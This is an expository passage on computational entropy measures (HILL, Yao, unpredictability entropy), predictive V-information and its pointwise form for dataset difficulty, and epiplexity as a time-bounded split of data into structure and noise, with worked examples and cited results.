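Many sources look partly random to a limited observer, so cryptographers also need to say how random. They usually start from min-entropy,

$$H_\infty(X) = -\log_2 \max_x \Pr[X=x],$$

which depends only on the likeliest outcome. A source with $k$ bits of min-entropy is one that even an unlimited observer guesses with probability at most $2^{-k}$. If all possible outcomes are equally likely, min-entropy and Shannon entropy are the same.

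HILL entropy takes its name from the initials of Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby. A source $X$ has at least $k$ bits of it if some source $Y$ with at least $k$ bits of min-entropy is computationally indistinguishable from $X$. Yao entropy uses compression instead. As Hsiao, Lu and Reyzin (2007), in *Conditional Computational Entropy, or Toward Separating Pseudoentropy from Compressibility*, state it, $X$ has at least $k$ bits if every efficient compressor $c$ with $\ell$-bit outputs and every efficient decompressor $d$ satisfy

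$$\Pr[d(c(X)) = X] \le 2^{\ell-k} + \varepsilon.$$

Squeezing the data into 10 bits fewer than $k$ then works at most about one time in a thousand.

Hsiao and colleagues added unpredictability entropy for cases where the observer holds related information $Z$. In its simplest form, $X$ has at least $k$ bits of unpredictability entropy given $Z$ if no efficient algorithm computes $X$ from $Z$ with probability above $2^{-k}$. A lecture abstract on Carmin.tv (2016), a site for recorded mathematics lectures, uses the example of a hashed password to explain why such a measure is needed. The hash leaves very few candidates for the password, so the password's Shannon entropy given the hash is close to zero, yet seeing the hash should not make the password much easier to guess.

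The table shows the measures for the generator that stretches 128 bits to 512, assuming that different seeds give different outputs, that the observer can try $2^{40}$ seeds, and that no attack beats trying seeds one by one.

| Measure | Output alone | Seed, given the output |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 128 bits | 0 bits |
| HILL entropy | 512 bits | About 0 bits |
| Yao entropy | 512 bits | About 88 bits |
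| Unpredictability entropy | 128 bits in the plain form, 512 in the smoothed form | About 88 bits |

The output has 512 bits of HILL entropy because it is indistinguishable from 512 coin flips, up to an advantage of about $2^{-88}$. Its Yao entropy is also 512 bits. An efficient compressor that shortened these strings would fail on coin flips, so compressing a string, decompressing it and checking whether the result matches the original would distinguish the two. The output's unpredictability entropy is 128 bits without smoothing, because with no $Z$ to work from, an efficient algorithm can print one fixed output and be right with probability $2^{-128}$. Hsiao and colleagues use a smoothed definition, which lets an indistinguishable source stand in for $X$ and raises the figure to 512 bits.

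An observer who sees the output and tries $2^{40}$ seeds finds the right 128-bit seed with probability about $2^{-88}$. The seed can also be compressed to 88 bits, because the decompressor can search for the other 40. But its HILL entropy is almost zero, because a single run of the generator checks whether a proposed seed fits the output, and that check would distinguish the real seed from any source with several plausible seeds.

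All these measures give lower bounds on how random something appears. Vadhan points out that the corresponding upper bound, in which a source has "at most $k$ bits" if it is indistinguishable from some source with at most $k$ bits, would be useless. Even $n$ perfect coin flips would qualify with $k$ no larger than a power of $\log n$, because a randomly chosen set of slightly more than polynomially many strings is enough to fool every efficient test. HILL entropy can therefore show that a source looks random to the observer, but being indistinguishable from a low-entropy source is not evidence of structure the observer could find.

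### Where the three come apart

For an observer without limits, all three notions reduce to min-entropy. *Computational analogues of entropy* (Barak, Shaltiel and Wigderson, 2003) compared three definitions of computational min-entropy and showed that whether they agree depends on the model of computation. Hsiao and colleagues show that when the observer also has related information, the notions form a one-way order, in which $k$ bits of HILL entropy guarantee $k$ bits of smoothed unpredictability entropy, which guarantee $k$ bits of Yao entropy. The seed in the table shows that the first guarantee does not hold in reverse.

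Hsiao and colleagues also separated Yao from HILL entropy. They used a pseudorandom generator to stretch an $n$-bit seed to a string of any chosen polynomial length $\lambda$, then attached a zero-knowledge proof that the string came from the generator. Such a proof lets an efficient checker verify this claim but reveals nothing else the checker could use. It relies on a public random string, which serves as $Z$.

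The HILL entropy of the string and proof together is below $3n+1$ bits. The generator has at most $2^n$ outputs, each with at most $2^{2n}$ valid proofs, so at most $2^{3n}$ pairs pass the check, and a source with more min-entropy would often produce pairs that fail it. The Yao entropy is at least $\lambda$ bits. If an efficient simulator may also choose the public string, it can attach fake proofs to truly random strings that no efficient compressor can distinguish from real ones. Since such a compressor cannot compress the random strings, it cannot compress the pseudorandom ones either. With a 4,096-bit seed and a million-bit output, the HILL entropy is under 12,289 bits and the Yao entropy is at least a million bits.

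An observer can thus be certain that a string is highly exceptional and still be unable to shorten it. The result assumes it is hard to tell squares from certain non-squares modulo a product of two large primes. It also depends on the public random string. As of 2007, it was not known whether high Yao entropy implies high HILL entropy without any related information.

None of these gaps appears when the unknown quantity is short. Hu and Vadhan (2025), in *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy*, treat variables with only polynomially many possible values, such as the next letter or word of a text. For these, being hard to guess and looking like a high-entropy source are equivalent, up to negligible terms. Similarly, for Shannon entropy, the amount by which the apparent entropy of $Y$ given $X$ exceeds the true entropy equals the extra code length, in bits,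 that the best efficient predictor needs compared with an unlimited one. Their new result is a single theorem that covers both cases and many other entropies.

### One bit that removes more than a hundred

Under the chain rule for ordinary entropy, learning an $\ell$-bit message lowers the entropy of whatever someone is trying to guess by at most $\ell$ bits. The rule also holds for Yao entropy and unpredictability entropy, with some loss in the size of the tests or the advantage they may have. It holds in the same way for HILL entropy when the observer starts with no related information. Krenn, Pietrzak and Wadia, in *A Counterexample to the Chain Rule for Conditional HILL Entropy*, proved that the rule fails for HILL entropy when the observer already has related information, provided that one-way permutations exist.

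The construction can be pictured as 300 sealed envelopes, each containing a different number that is either red or black. The outside of each envelope shows the number's image under a one-way permutation, so anyone can check which envelope a given number came from, but nobody with limited computing power can read a sealed envelope or guess its colour better than chance. A coin flip decides which colour 200 of the numbers have, and the remaining 100 have the other. Suppose red is the majority colour. Somebody then opens all 100 black envelopes and a random 50 of the red ones. The unknown quantity $X$ is the set of opened numbers.

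An observer shown a candidate for this set sees 100 black numbers and 50 red ones. It would see the same if black were in the majority and somebody had opened a random half of each colour. The two procedures are indistinguishable to the observer because the colours in the sealed envelopes are hidden, and opening a random half of each colour allows so many possible sets that $X$ has at least 292 bits of HILL entropy.

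Suppose the observer now learns that red is in the majority. It can check that the set contains all 100 black numbers, so only the choice of 50 from the 200 red numbers remains random, which amounts to about 158 bits. The one-bit message has removed about 134 bits of apparent randomness. For larger versions, Krenn and colleagues show that the bit removes more than 40 per cent of the HILL entropy, even if the entropy afterwards is held to a very weak standard, under which it only has to hold against tests of a fixed polynomial size with an advantage below 99 per cent.

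An unlimited observer learns nothing from the message, because the outsides of the envelopes already determine every number and colour. The entropy of $X$ was therefore 158 bits all along. The limited observer benefits because the message replaces a computation that this observer could not have done, and the size of the benefit does not depend on the message's length.

Pietrzak and Skórski (2015), in *The chain rule for HILL pseudoentropy, revisited*, describe using chain rules to determine how much apparent randomness $X$, which might be a secret key, retains after a leak. An engineer with a chain rule could bound the damage by counting the leaked bits, but if no such rule holds, a single bit may do far more damage when the attacker already has related data. Chain rules do hold for several modified versions of HILL entropy, and Krenn and colleagues leave open whether the standard definition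 is the natural one.

Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity has a similar defect. Without a time limit, describing a pair of strings takes about as many bits as describing one string and then using it to describe the other, whichever comes first. Goldberg and colleagues note that this symmetry fails in general when programs must run quickly. For an observer with limited computation, the information in the parts therefore does not always add up to the information in the whole.

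## How much information can a given class of predictors use?

The cryptographic measures cover every efficient algorithm. Machine-learning researchers more often want to know how much one kind of model, such as a linear classifier or a particular neural network, can learn about $Y$ from $X$. Xu and colleagues measure this with predictive V-information, which limits the observer to a fixed set $V$ of predictors.

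### The predictive family

A predictor $f$ takes a value $x$ and returns a probability distribution $f[x]$ over the possible values of $Y$. It must also return a distribution $f[\varnothing]$ when it gets no input. The observer's two entropies are the average numbers of bits needed to encode $Y$ with the best predictor in $V$, without and with $X$:

$$H_V(Y) = \inf_{f \in V} E[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)], \qquad H_V(Y|X) = \inf_{f \in V} E[-\log_2 f[X](Y)].$$

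The symbol inf stands for the lowest value that predictors in $V$ reach or approach. V-information is the difference:

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y|X).$$

The set $V$ has to satisfy a condition that Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If any predictor in $V$ ever outputs a distribution $P$, then $V$ must also contain a predictor that outputs $P$ whatever the input, including no input. Most neural networks meet this condition because setting some weights to zero makes the network ignore its input.

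Without optional ignorance, V-information can be negative, and it can be positive even when $X$ and $Y$ are independent. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are independent fair coin flips and $V$ contains a single predictor, which gives each side probability 1/2 without an input but gives probability 0.9 to $Y = x$ when it receives $x$. Then $H_V(Y)$ is 1 bit and $H_V(Y|X)$ is about 1.74 bits, so $X$ carries −0.74 bits of information about $Y$. Now suppose $Y$ lands heads nine times in ten, independently of $X$, and the only predictor gives heads probability 1/2 without an input and 0.9 with any input. Then $X$ appears to carry 0.53 bits. Xu and colleagues prove that under optional ignorance V-information is never negative, and is zero whenever $X$ and $Y$ are independent.

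### Mutual information and R² as special cases

If $V$ contains every possible predictor, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. A predictor's average code length is $H(Y|X)$ plus a penalty for using the wrong probabilities. The penalty is never negative, and it is zero for the predictor that outputs the true distribution of $Y$ given $x$, which $V$ contains.

A much smaller family gives the coefficient of determination, $R^2$, the share of the variance of $Y$ that a linear regression explains. Let each predictor output a normal distribution with variance 1/2, whose mean is a linear function of $x$ plus a constant. The negative natural logarithm of its density at $y$ is then the squared error plus a constant, so the best predictor is the least-squares regression line and

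$$I_V(X \to Y) = R^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

If $Y$ has variance 4 and the regression explains three quarters of it, the V-information is 3 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). When $X$ and $Y$ are jointly normal, their mutual information is only 0.69 nats, so a restricted observer can gain more from $X$ than an unlimited one. This happens because the fixed variance of 1/2 makes the restricted observer a poor predictor of $Y$ before it receives $X$. In classification, a family that can output the true label frequencies starts from the same entropy as Shannon's observer, so its V-information can't exceed the mutual information.

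### The exclusive-or example

Let $A$ and $B$ be independent fair bits, let $X$ be the pair $(A, B)$, and let $Y$ be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. The pair determines $Y$, so the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is 1 bit.

A linear predictor computes a score $s = w_1A + w_2B + c$ and gives $Y = 1$ the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The two inputs with $Y = 1$ get the scores $c + w_1$ and $c + w_2$, and the two with $Y = 0$ get $c$ and $c + w_1 + w_2$. Both pairs average $m = c + (w_1+w_2)/2$. The code length is a convex function of the score, so giving every input the score $m$ would never make the average code longer. A constant score ignores the input, and the best constant prediction for a fair bit is 1/2, which gives a code length of 1 bit. The V-information is therefore 0 bits.

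We now replace $A$ with the computed feature $C = A \oplus B$, where $\oplus$ is exclusive-or, and keep $B$. A linear predictor with score $20C - 10$ gives the correct label a probability of about 0.99995, so its log loss is less than 0.0001 bits. Larger weights bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the V-information is now 1 bit.

The replacement is a one-to-one renaming, because $A = C \oplus B$. *Conditional probing* (2021) notes that two representations related in this way are equally useful to an observer that may use every function. The data processing inequality holds for such an observer because it could compute the feature itself. For the same reason, $T$ can't raise the V-information for a restricted observer if, for each predictor $f$ in $V$, $V$ also contains the predictor that first applies $T$ and then $f$. Linear predictors don't meet this condition, since a linear score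 of $C$ is not a linear score of $A$ and $B$. If $V$ contains all polynomial-time predictors, only a function outside polynomial time can create usable information.

Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation because a feature only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is about wording. Shannon's theorem about mutual information still holds, but V-information doesn't obey the corresponding rule.

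V-information also depends on direction. Suppose a linear predictor receives $Y$ and predicts the pair $X = (A,B)$ by scoring each of its four possible values. If $Y = 0$, the pair is 00 or 11, and if $Y = 1$, it is 01 or 10. The predictor can learn this, which reduces its uncertainty from 2 bits to 1. The V-information from $Y$ to $X$ is therefore 1 bit, although it is zero from $X$ to $Y$.

One-way functions give a larger asymmetry, because an efficient observer can compute $h(x)$ from $x$ but can't recover $x$ from $h(x)$. The asymmetry holds only if the observer has to produce its prediction, rather than just score a proposed answer. When $h$ is a permutation, a predictor given $y$ could assign probability 1 to the $x$ that satisfies $h(x) = y$, and it could check any candidate with a single evaluation of $h$. The definition of V-information allows such a predictor, so whoever chooses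 $V$ has to exclude it.

Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that the rule $H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X)$ fails for V-entropy in general, and suggest that it might hold if $V$ is a mathematically simple set such as the polynomial-time functions. The earlier example of $f(x)$ followed by $x$ makes that unlikely for predictors that must produce their answers, because the observer needs more bits in total when it reads $f(x)$ first.

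### Estimating it from samples

Nobody knows the true distribution of real data, so researchers estimate V-information by choosing the best predictors for $N$ samples. Xu and colleagues bound the error. If every predictor's log-probabilities lie between $-B$ and $B$, then with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$ the estimate differs from the true value by at most

$$4R_N(V) + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

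$R_N(V)$ is the Rademacher complexity of the log-probabilities, which measures how closely the best function in a class can match random plus and minus signs attached to $N$ samples. It usually shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. The dimension of $X$ matters only through this term, which can stay small for a simple class even when the data are high-dimensional.

The bound is loose. With $B = 5$, 10,000 samples and 98 per cent confidence, the second term alone is 0.30 nats, or 0.44 bits, which is large for a yes-or-no label that carries at most 1 bit. With a million samples, the term falls to 0.044 bits. The theorem also assumes that the researcher finds the best predictor in $V$ for the samples, which training a neural network does not guarantee.

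Even so, the popular neural estimators of mutual information have no comparable guarantee. One of them, CPC, can never return more than the logarithm of its batch size, so a batch of 128 limits it to 7 bits. Another, NWJ, has a variance of at least $(e^I - 1)/N$ at its optimum, where $I$ is the true information in nats and $N$ is the number of samples. If $I$ is 20 nats, reducing this lower bound to 1 takes about 485 million samples.

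### Recovering trees and hiding attributes

Xu and colleagues tried V-information on structure learning, the task of finding which variables depend directly on which others. When the dependences form a tree, the Chow–Liu algorithm of 1968 weights every pair of variables by their mutual information and picks the tree with the largest total weight. Xu and colleagues replaced mutual information with V-information and searched over directed trees, because each pair then has a weight in each direction.

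The simulations used trees of 7 to 20 variables, each a 10-dimensional vector, with 10 to 5,000 samples and ten repetitions. The competing methods used the neural estimators CPC, NWJ and MINE with the same network architecture. V-information gave much more accurate trees at all sample sizes, even though its predictors assumed the wrong kind of distribution. With normal-distribution predictors, about 100 samples were enough to recover a star-shaped tree in which 19 variables depended on one. In a second test, on 660 simulated measurements of 20 genes, cubic polynomial predictors identified regulatory links better than four standard estimators of mutual information.

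These gains could come simply from easier estimation, but a video experiment isolates the role of computation. Xu and colleagues took 20-frame clips of two moving digits and used PixelCNN++, a neural network that models images, as the predictive family. When the motion was partly random, the method recovered the order of the frames perfectly. When the motion was deterministic, every pair of frames had the same mutual information, so the ordinary Chow–Liu algorithm could not determine their order. V-information still recovered the order for frames fewer than nine steps apart, though the values were more erratic because the network overfitted.

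The fairness experiment exposes a weakness. Fair representation learning turns a person's record into features from which nobody should be able to infer a sensitive attribute such as gender or age. Existing methods train the features against an adversary that tries to guess the attribute, and Xu and colleagues show that under some assumptions this minimises V-information for the adversary's family of predictors. They trained features against three families: a kernel method that averages over nearby examples, two-layer networks and three-layer networks. They then attacked each set of features with all three families, using census, credit and health data.

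The features usually leaked least to the predictor family used in training. In one case, a two-layer network attacking features trained against the kernel method reached an AUC of 0.857. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Near-zero V-information therefore does not protect against an observer outside $V$.

### The difficulty of a single example

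Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, turned the measure into a score for individual examples. They fine-tune a model twice, once on inputs with their labels to get $g'$ and once on empty inputs with the same labels to get $g$. The pointwise V-information of an example $(x, y)$ is

$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 g'[x](y) - \log_2 g[\varnothing](y).$$

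With three equally common labels, a model scores 1.43 bits on an example if it gives the right label a probability of 0.9, and −1.74 bits if it gives that label 0.1. The average score over the whole distribution is the V-information, so a low average means the dataset is hard for that model.

Much of their analysis concerns SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. They altered the input in different ways and fine-tuned the language model BERT separately for each alteration. The table gives the average pointwise V-information in bits. With three balanced labels, the maximum would be about 1.58.

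| Input | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 1.188 | 1.064 | 1.309 |
| Both, with the words shuffled | 1.130 | 0.984 | 1.224 |
| Second sentence only | 0.573 | 0.553 | 0.585 |
| First sentence only | 0.032 | −0.016 | −0.016 |

Shuffling the words reduces the information by less than 0.1 bits, although entailment ought to depend heavily on word order. The second sentence alone gives about half the information, which suggests that the writers left clues to the label in their phrasing. In a hate speech dataset, posts carried 0.724 bits about their label, and keeping only 50 potentially offensive words left 0.490 bits.

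The lowest scores also helped to find wrong labels in CoLA, a test of grammaticality. "Cynthia chewed", for instance, was marked ungrammatical and scored −3.51 bits.

More recent work uses the score to manage training data and to study texts that AI systems read. *Quality over Quantity* (2025) reduces large training sets using each example's pointwise V-information. *Empowering Large Language Models in Wireless Communication* (2025) uses the score during fine-tuning to measure how much a question raises the model's probability of the right answer.

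Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, applied it to over six million product listings on the online marketplace Etsy to test whether sellers' texts had become more informative for AI shopping agents after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The language model GPT-5-mini decided whether to select or pass over each listing, and a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, learned to predict those decisions with and without the text. In a sample balanced between the two decisions, older listings carried 0.645 bits about the decision out of a possible 1, and newer ones carried 0.143 bits more.

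When GPT-5-mini reworded older listings, the figure rose by only 0.018 bits, so AI-assisted writing by itself doesn't seem to explain the change. Drug descriptions, which follow fixed templates, showed no shift. In a survey of human readers, the newer listings carried 0.015 bits less about the readers' own choices, a difference compatible with zero. The data are observational, so they can't establish that sellers were adapting to AI agents, but they do show that the information one class of observers can use in a text can change while the amount another class can use stays about the same.

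### Is the choice of V arbitrary?

V-information has no definite value until somebody picks $V$, which could be seen as a weakness, and the fairness results show how much the choice can matter. Xu and colleagues regard the explicit choice as an advantage, because neural estimators of mutual information also depend on assumptions, but the effects of those assumptions are hidden. When the question is about a particular observer, that observer's abilities also determine much of the choice.

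The choice matters more for some datasets than for others. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that different language models largely agreed on which SNLI examples were hard, with correlations above 0.80, but on CoLA the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.65. In the Etsy study, most estimates of the increase stayed between 0.09 and 0.17 bits when Frey and Ethayarajh changed the models and prompts. But agreement among similar language models is weak evidence about a very different observer.

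### Upward bias

Choosing and scoring predictors on the same samples tends to make the estimate of V-information too high, because the predictors fit chance patterns in those samples. Suppose a logistic regression has 100 inputs that are unrelated to a yes-or-no label. With 1,000 samples, standard large-sample theory predicts an apparent V-information of about 100/2,000 nats, or 0.07 bits, when the true value is zero.

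*Ordered V-information Growth* (Ghosh and Motani, 2025) studies this bias for continuous $X$ and discrete $Y$, and finds it even in shallow neural networks. The paper's first correction subtracts the estimate obtained from independent versions of $X$ and $Y$, which reflects only chance patterns. This can overcorrect. A network large enough to memorise every label scores perfectly on both the real and the independent data, so the difference is zero even if $X$ does predict $Y$.

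Ghosh and Motani therefore build a sequence of families of increasing complexity, ending with $V$, compute the corrected estimate for each and keep the largest. They prove that this ordered version gives a tighter lower bound on the true V-information than the plain estimate and converges better. In their experiments it also outperformed the best existing methods at estimating mutual information and dataset complexity.

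Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid most of the bias by scoring the predictors on held-out examples. The estimates then tend to be too low, because overfitting makes predictions on new examples worse. Their estimates were lowest after ten passes through the SNLI training data, although accuracy had dropped only slightly.

### The search for the predictor

Like the time-bounded complexity $K^t$, V-information doesn't measure how hard it is to find the best predictor. This undermines the RSA example that motivated the measure. Suppose $V$ contains every network large enough to decrypt a message and then classify it. One of these networks has the secret key in its weights. The encrypted text then has as much V-information as the plain text, even though no known training method would find that network in a reasonable time.

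More data doesn't solve the problem. The estimation theorem still applies, and with enough samples the best-fitting network would be close to the right one, but finding it would amount to breaking the cipher. In practice, a researcher would train a network, see it fail, and report a V-information near zero. Frey and Ethayarajh acknowledge that training a large language model isn't guaranteed to find the optimum, but they assume that the trained model is the best in its family.

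One response is to measure what an observer can predict after learning from a given amount of data. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) does this for an agent that starts with prior beliefs about the predictors and updates them on $N$ observations. Under certain conditions, its measure converges to V-information as $N$ grows. The measure accounts for limited data but not limited computation, because it assumes the agent can update its beliefs exactly, however much computation that takes. Another response is to count only the predictors that a particular training procedure reaches. The result then depends on that procedure as well as the data, and the optimum in the theory no longer applies.

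### Predictability without a measure of structure

Suppose $X$ is a string of 1,000 random bits. In the first of two datasets, $Y$ is a copy of one bit of $X$. In the second, the first 20 bits of $X$ select one of about a million entries in a fixed table of random bits, and $Y$ is that entry. For a family that can represent both rules, the V-information is 1 bit in the first dataset and very nearly 1 bit in the second. But a learner needs about 10 bits to record which position to copy, and about a million bits to record the table.

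Description-length methods do count the bits that learning requires. Rissanen data analysis, for example, measures how many bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver that has the same inputs and model. Ethayarajh and colleagues reject it as a measure of dataset difficulty because its result depends on the order of the examples, whereas V-information depends only on their distribution. That is a sound reason for comparing datasets with V-information instead, but to measure how much structure a learner has acquired, we have to return to the two-part code and count both the length of the predictor and the bits it leaves unexplained.

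## How can data be divided into learnable structure and leftover noise?

Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity using a two-part code with a time limit. Among probabilistic models that run within the limit, they choose the one that minimizes the length of the model's description plus the length of the data's description given the model. The first length is the data's epiplexity, which they count as structure, and the second is its time-bounded entropy, which they count as noise.

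### The definition

A $T$-time probabilistic model over $n$-bit strings is a program $P$ that can, within $T(n)$ steps, either return the probability $P(x)$ of a given string $x$ or use random bits to generate a sample. The probabilities must add up to 1 over all strings, and the samples must follow that distribution. A language model that predicts one token at a time can both compute probabilities and generate samples.

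For a random variable $X$, the best model is

$$P^* = \arg\min_P \{\,|P| + E[\log_2 1/P(X)]\,\},$$

where $P$ ranges over all $T$-time models and $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits. If several programs tie, the shortest one counts. Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy are the two parts of the minimum:

$$S_T(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = E[\log_2 1/P^*(X)].$$

In machine learning, $X$ stands for a whole dataset, usually many independent samples from one distribution. Tasks such as image classification use a conditional version, $S_T(Y|X)$ and $H_T(Y|X)$, in which the model receives $X$ and has to predict only $Y$.

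The conditional version distinguishes the two datasets that V-information does not. In one, $Y$ copies a fixed bit of the 1,000-bit string $X$. In the other, 20 bits of $X$ select an entry in a fixed table of about a million random bits. A model that ignores $X$ needs 1 bit per example to encode $Y$ in either dataset. Recording which position to copy takes about 10 bits, so the copying rule shortens the total description even for a small dataset. Storing a table entry adds 1 bit to the model and saves 1 bit each time an example selects that entry, so the table shortens the total only when there are more than about a million examples. With 1,000 examples, the best model for the second dataset has almost no structure and leaves 1,000 bits of noise. With 100 million examples, it has about a million bits of structure and leaves almost no noise. These figures follow from the definition, though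 Finzi and colleagues don't discuss this case.

Epiplexity thus depends on how much data there is, and it counts a table of random bits as structure if the data use the table often enough. Finzi and colleagues accept this, saying that epiplexity measures the amount of structure whatever its content and that a high value doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task. Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026), in *Compositional Objectives*, make a similar complaint about a quick approximation to epiplexity that others had proposed as a training signal. They construct two representations of the same inputs that get identical scores under the approximation, although one allows perfect linear classification and the other allows only guessing. Epiplexity itself has the same limitation, since a useful table and a useless one of the same length can have the same epiplexity.

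### Bounds and simple cases

The total $S_T + H_T$ satisfies

$$H(X) \le S_T(X) + H_T(X) \le n + c.$$

The lower bound holds because no model can encode the data in fewer bits than its Shannon entropy on average. The upper bound holds because the observer can always treat the data as coin flips, which takes $n$ bits plus a program of constant length $c$. A larger time limit never increases the total, since any model that runs within a shorter limit also runs within a longer one. Epiplexity alone can rise or fall, and in a cellular-automaton experiment by Finzi and colleagues it rose and then fell as compute increased.

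For a million fair coin flips, the time-bounded entropy is at least a million bits. The total is at most a million plus $c$, so the epiplexity is at most $c$. A második example is a million-bit string that alternates between 0 and 1 and is equally likely to start with either digit. A short program can give each of the two possible strings a probability of 1/2, so the data has a small constant amount of structure and about 1 bit of noise.

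### Pseudorandom output

Let $G$ be a pseudorandom generator that stretches $k$ random bits, written $U_k$, to $n$ bits, and suppose efficient tests have an advantage of at most $\varepsilon$. Finzi and colleagues prove that for every polynomial time limit

$$n - 2 - n\varepsilon < H_{\mathrm{Poly}}(G(U_k)) \le n + c, \qquad S_{\mathrm{Poly}}(G(U_k)) \le c + n\varepsilon.$$

The output therefore consists almost entirely of noise, even though a short program produces it. If the output is a million bits long and no efficient test has an advantage above one in a billion, its time-bounded entropy is more than 999,997 bits. With a 128-bit seed, its Shannon entropy is at most 128 bits, and its time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is at most 128 bits plus the length of the generator.

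The proof turns any fast model $P$ into a set of tests. For each whole number $t$ from 1 to $n$, a test checks whether $P$ gives the string a probability of at least $2^{-(n-t)}$, which means that $P$ saves at least $t$ bits on it. Because probabilities add up to 1, at most $2^{n-t}$ strings can pass, so coin flips pass with probability at most $2^{-t}$. The generator's output passes with probability at most $2^{-t} + \varepsilon$, since otherwise the test would distinguish it from coin flips. The average saving is at most the sum of these probabilities over all $t$, which is less than $1 + n\varepsilon$. So no fast model compresses the output by much more than a bit on average, and since the total can't exceed $n + c$, the model itself must be very short.

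These tests contain $P$, and the definition doesn't limit the computation used to find $P$. The generator must therefore be secure against non-uniform attackers, who receive a polynomial amount of advice for each input length. Preparing this advice may have taken unlimited computation, but the advice helps little because it is fixed before the seed is drawn.

It follows that a deterministic function can raise time-bounded entropy:

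$$H_{\mathrm{Poly}}(G(U_k)) - H_{\mathrm{Poly}}(U_k) > n - k - n\varepsilon - c.$$

Using a pseudorandom generator to stretch a random 128-bit seed to a million bits adds about 999,872 bits of entropy for a computationally bounded observer, up to a constant. Shannon entropy can't increase this way, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computation, who could work back to the seed. With enough time for $2^{128}$ trials, a model could compute a string's probability by adding up the probabilities of all the seeds that produce it. The total description length would then fall to about 128 bits plus the length of the generator's code.

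Applying a one-to-one function to data adds little to the total if the function is easy to undo, since an observer can map each new string back and apply the old model to it. Finzi and colleagues bound the increase by the length of a fast program for the inverse. Their definition seems to require slightly more, because a model must also produce samples, and this needs a fast program for the function itself. They advise people who make synthetic data to choose functions without simple, fast inverses.

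The theorem about $G$ shows only that computation can create noise. Finzi and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that it can also create structure without any general limit. If so, the epiplexity of a program's output could exceed the program's length by more than a constant, even for an observer with more time than the program used.

### The order of prediction

Shannon's chain rule gives the same total whether an observer predicts $X$ and then $Y$ or the reverse. Let $f$ be a one-way permutation, let $X$ be $n$ random bits and let $Y = f(X)$. Finzi and colleagues prove that for every constant $c$ and all sufficiently large $n$,

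$$H_{\mathrm{Poly}}(Y) + H_{\mathrm{Poly}}(X|Y) > H_{\mathrm{Poly}}(X) + H_{\mathrm{Poly}}(Y|X) + c\log n.$$

Both $X$ and $Y$ are uniformly random, so encoding either one alone takes $n$ bits, up to a constant. Predicting $Y = f(X)$ from $X$ takes only a constant number of bits, because a model can compute $f$. Predicting $X$ from $Y$ takes more, because $f$ is hard to invert. Running the model's sampler once on $Y$ is an attempt to invert $f$, and its chance of success equals the average probability that the model gives to the correct $X$, so this average must be negligible. The average code length is at least the logarithm of one over that average probability, so it eventually exceeds any constant multiple of $\log n$. For example, if no efficient attack succeeds with probability above $2^{-80}$, encoding $Y$ and then $X$ takes at least 80 bits more than encoding $X$ and then $Y$, up to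 a constant.

The proof depends on the requirement that models produce samples. This requirement excludes the predictor that V-information allows, which can check a proposed $x$ but can't find one.

If a model can predict in both directions and fits the easy direction well, its probabilities must violate Bayes' theorem. For at least one string, the joint probabilities from the two directions differ by a factor that grows with $n$.

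*A Duality Between One-Way Functions and Average-Case Symmetry of Information* (Hirahara, Ilango and colleagues, 2023) proves a corresponding result for Kolmogorov complexity. It shows that one-way functions exist if and only if symmetry of information fails on average for a probabilistic form of time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity. Researchers in the 1990s had shown that if the symmetry holds, one-way functions do not exist. The dependence on order therefore also arises outside Finzi and colleagues' definition of entropy.

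### How much structure does the theory guarantee?

All the examples so far except the lookup table have almost no epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues prove that if one-way functions secure against non-uniform attackers exist, then there is a sequence of $n$-bit random variables $X_n$ whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to $\log n$.

The construction uses a pseudorandom function $F_K$, which anyone with the key $K$ can compute quickly but no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random function without the key. For an $m$-bit key, $X$ consists of a random $m$-bit input $x$ followed by the output $F_K(x)$, which has about $4m$ bits. A model that contains the key takes $m$ bits plus a constant to describe, and leaves only the $m$ bits of $x$ unexplained. The total description length is therefore about $2m$ bits, compared with about $5m$ for a model that treats all of $X$ as random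 bits.

The last step is to rule out much shorter models that happen to fit. A program that fits the data for one key gives a test that can recognise $F_K$ from a single output, so each program can fit only a negligible share of all keys. There are only about $2m$ programs of up to $\log_2 m$ bits, so together they also fit only a negligible share. At least one key is therefore not fitted by any of them, and its best model is longer than $\log_2 m$ bits.

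This guarantee is very weak. With a million-bit key, the data are about 5 million bits long and the theorem guarantees only 20 bits of structure, although the model with the key contains a million bits. Finzi and colleagues call the amount very modest and contrast it with the power-law growth they see in some natural data.

The bound is weak because the assumption only makes each program's share of keys negligible, so the counting step can rule out only a polynomial number of programs. Under the stronger assumption that efficient tests have an advantage of at most $2^{-\sqrt{m}}$, the same argument would rule out nearly all program lengths up to $\sqrt{m}$, or about 1,000 bits for a million-bit key.

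### A pseudorandom function with one fixed key

The definition limits how long $P^*$ may run, but not how long it may take to find $P^*$. For example, a learner might be given a file of 128 million bits containing a pseudorandom function's outputs for the inputs 1 to 1,000,000, where the function has a 128-bit key and 128-bit outputs. Finzi and colleagues mention that Jax, a software library for machine learning, generates random numbers in much the same way. The calculation below follows from their definition, but they do not report it.

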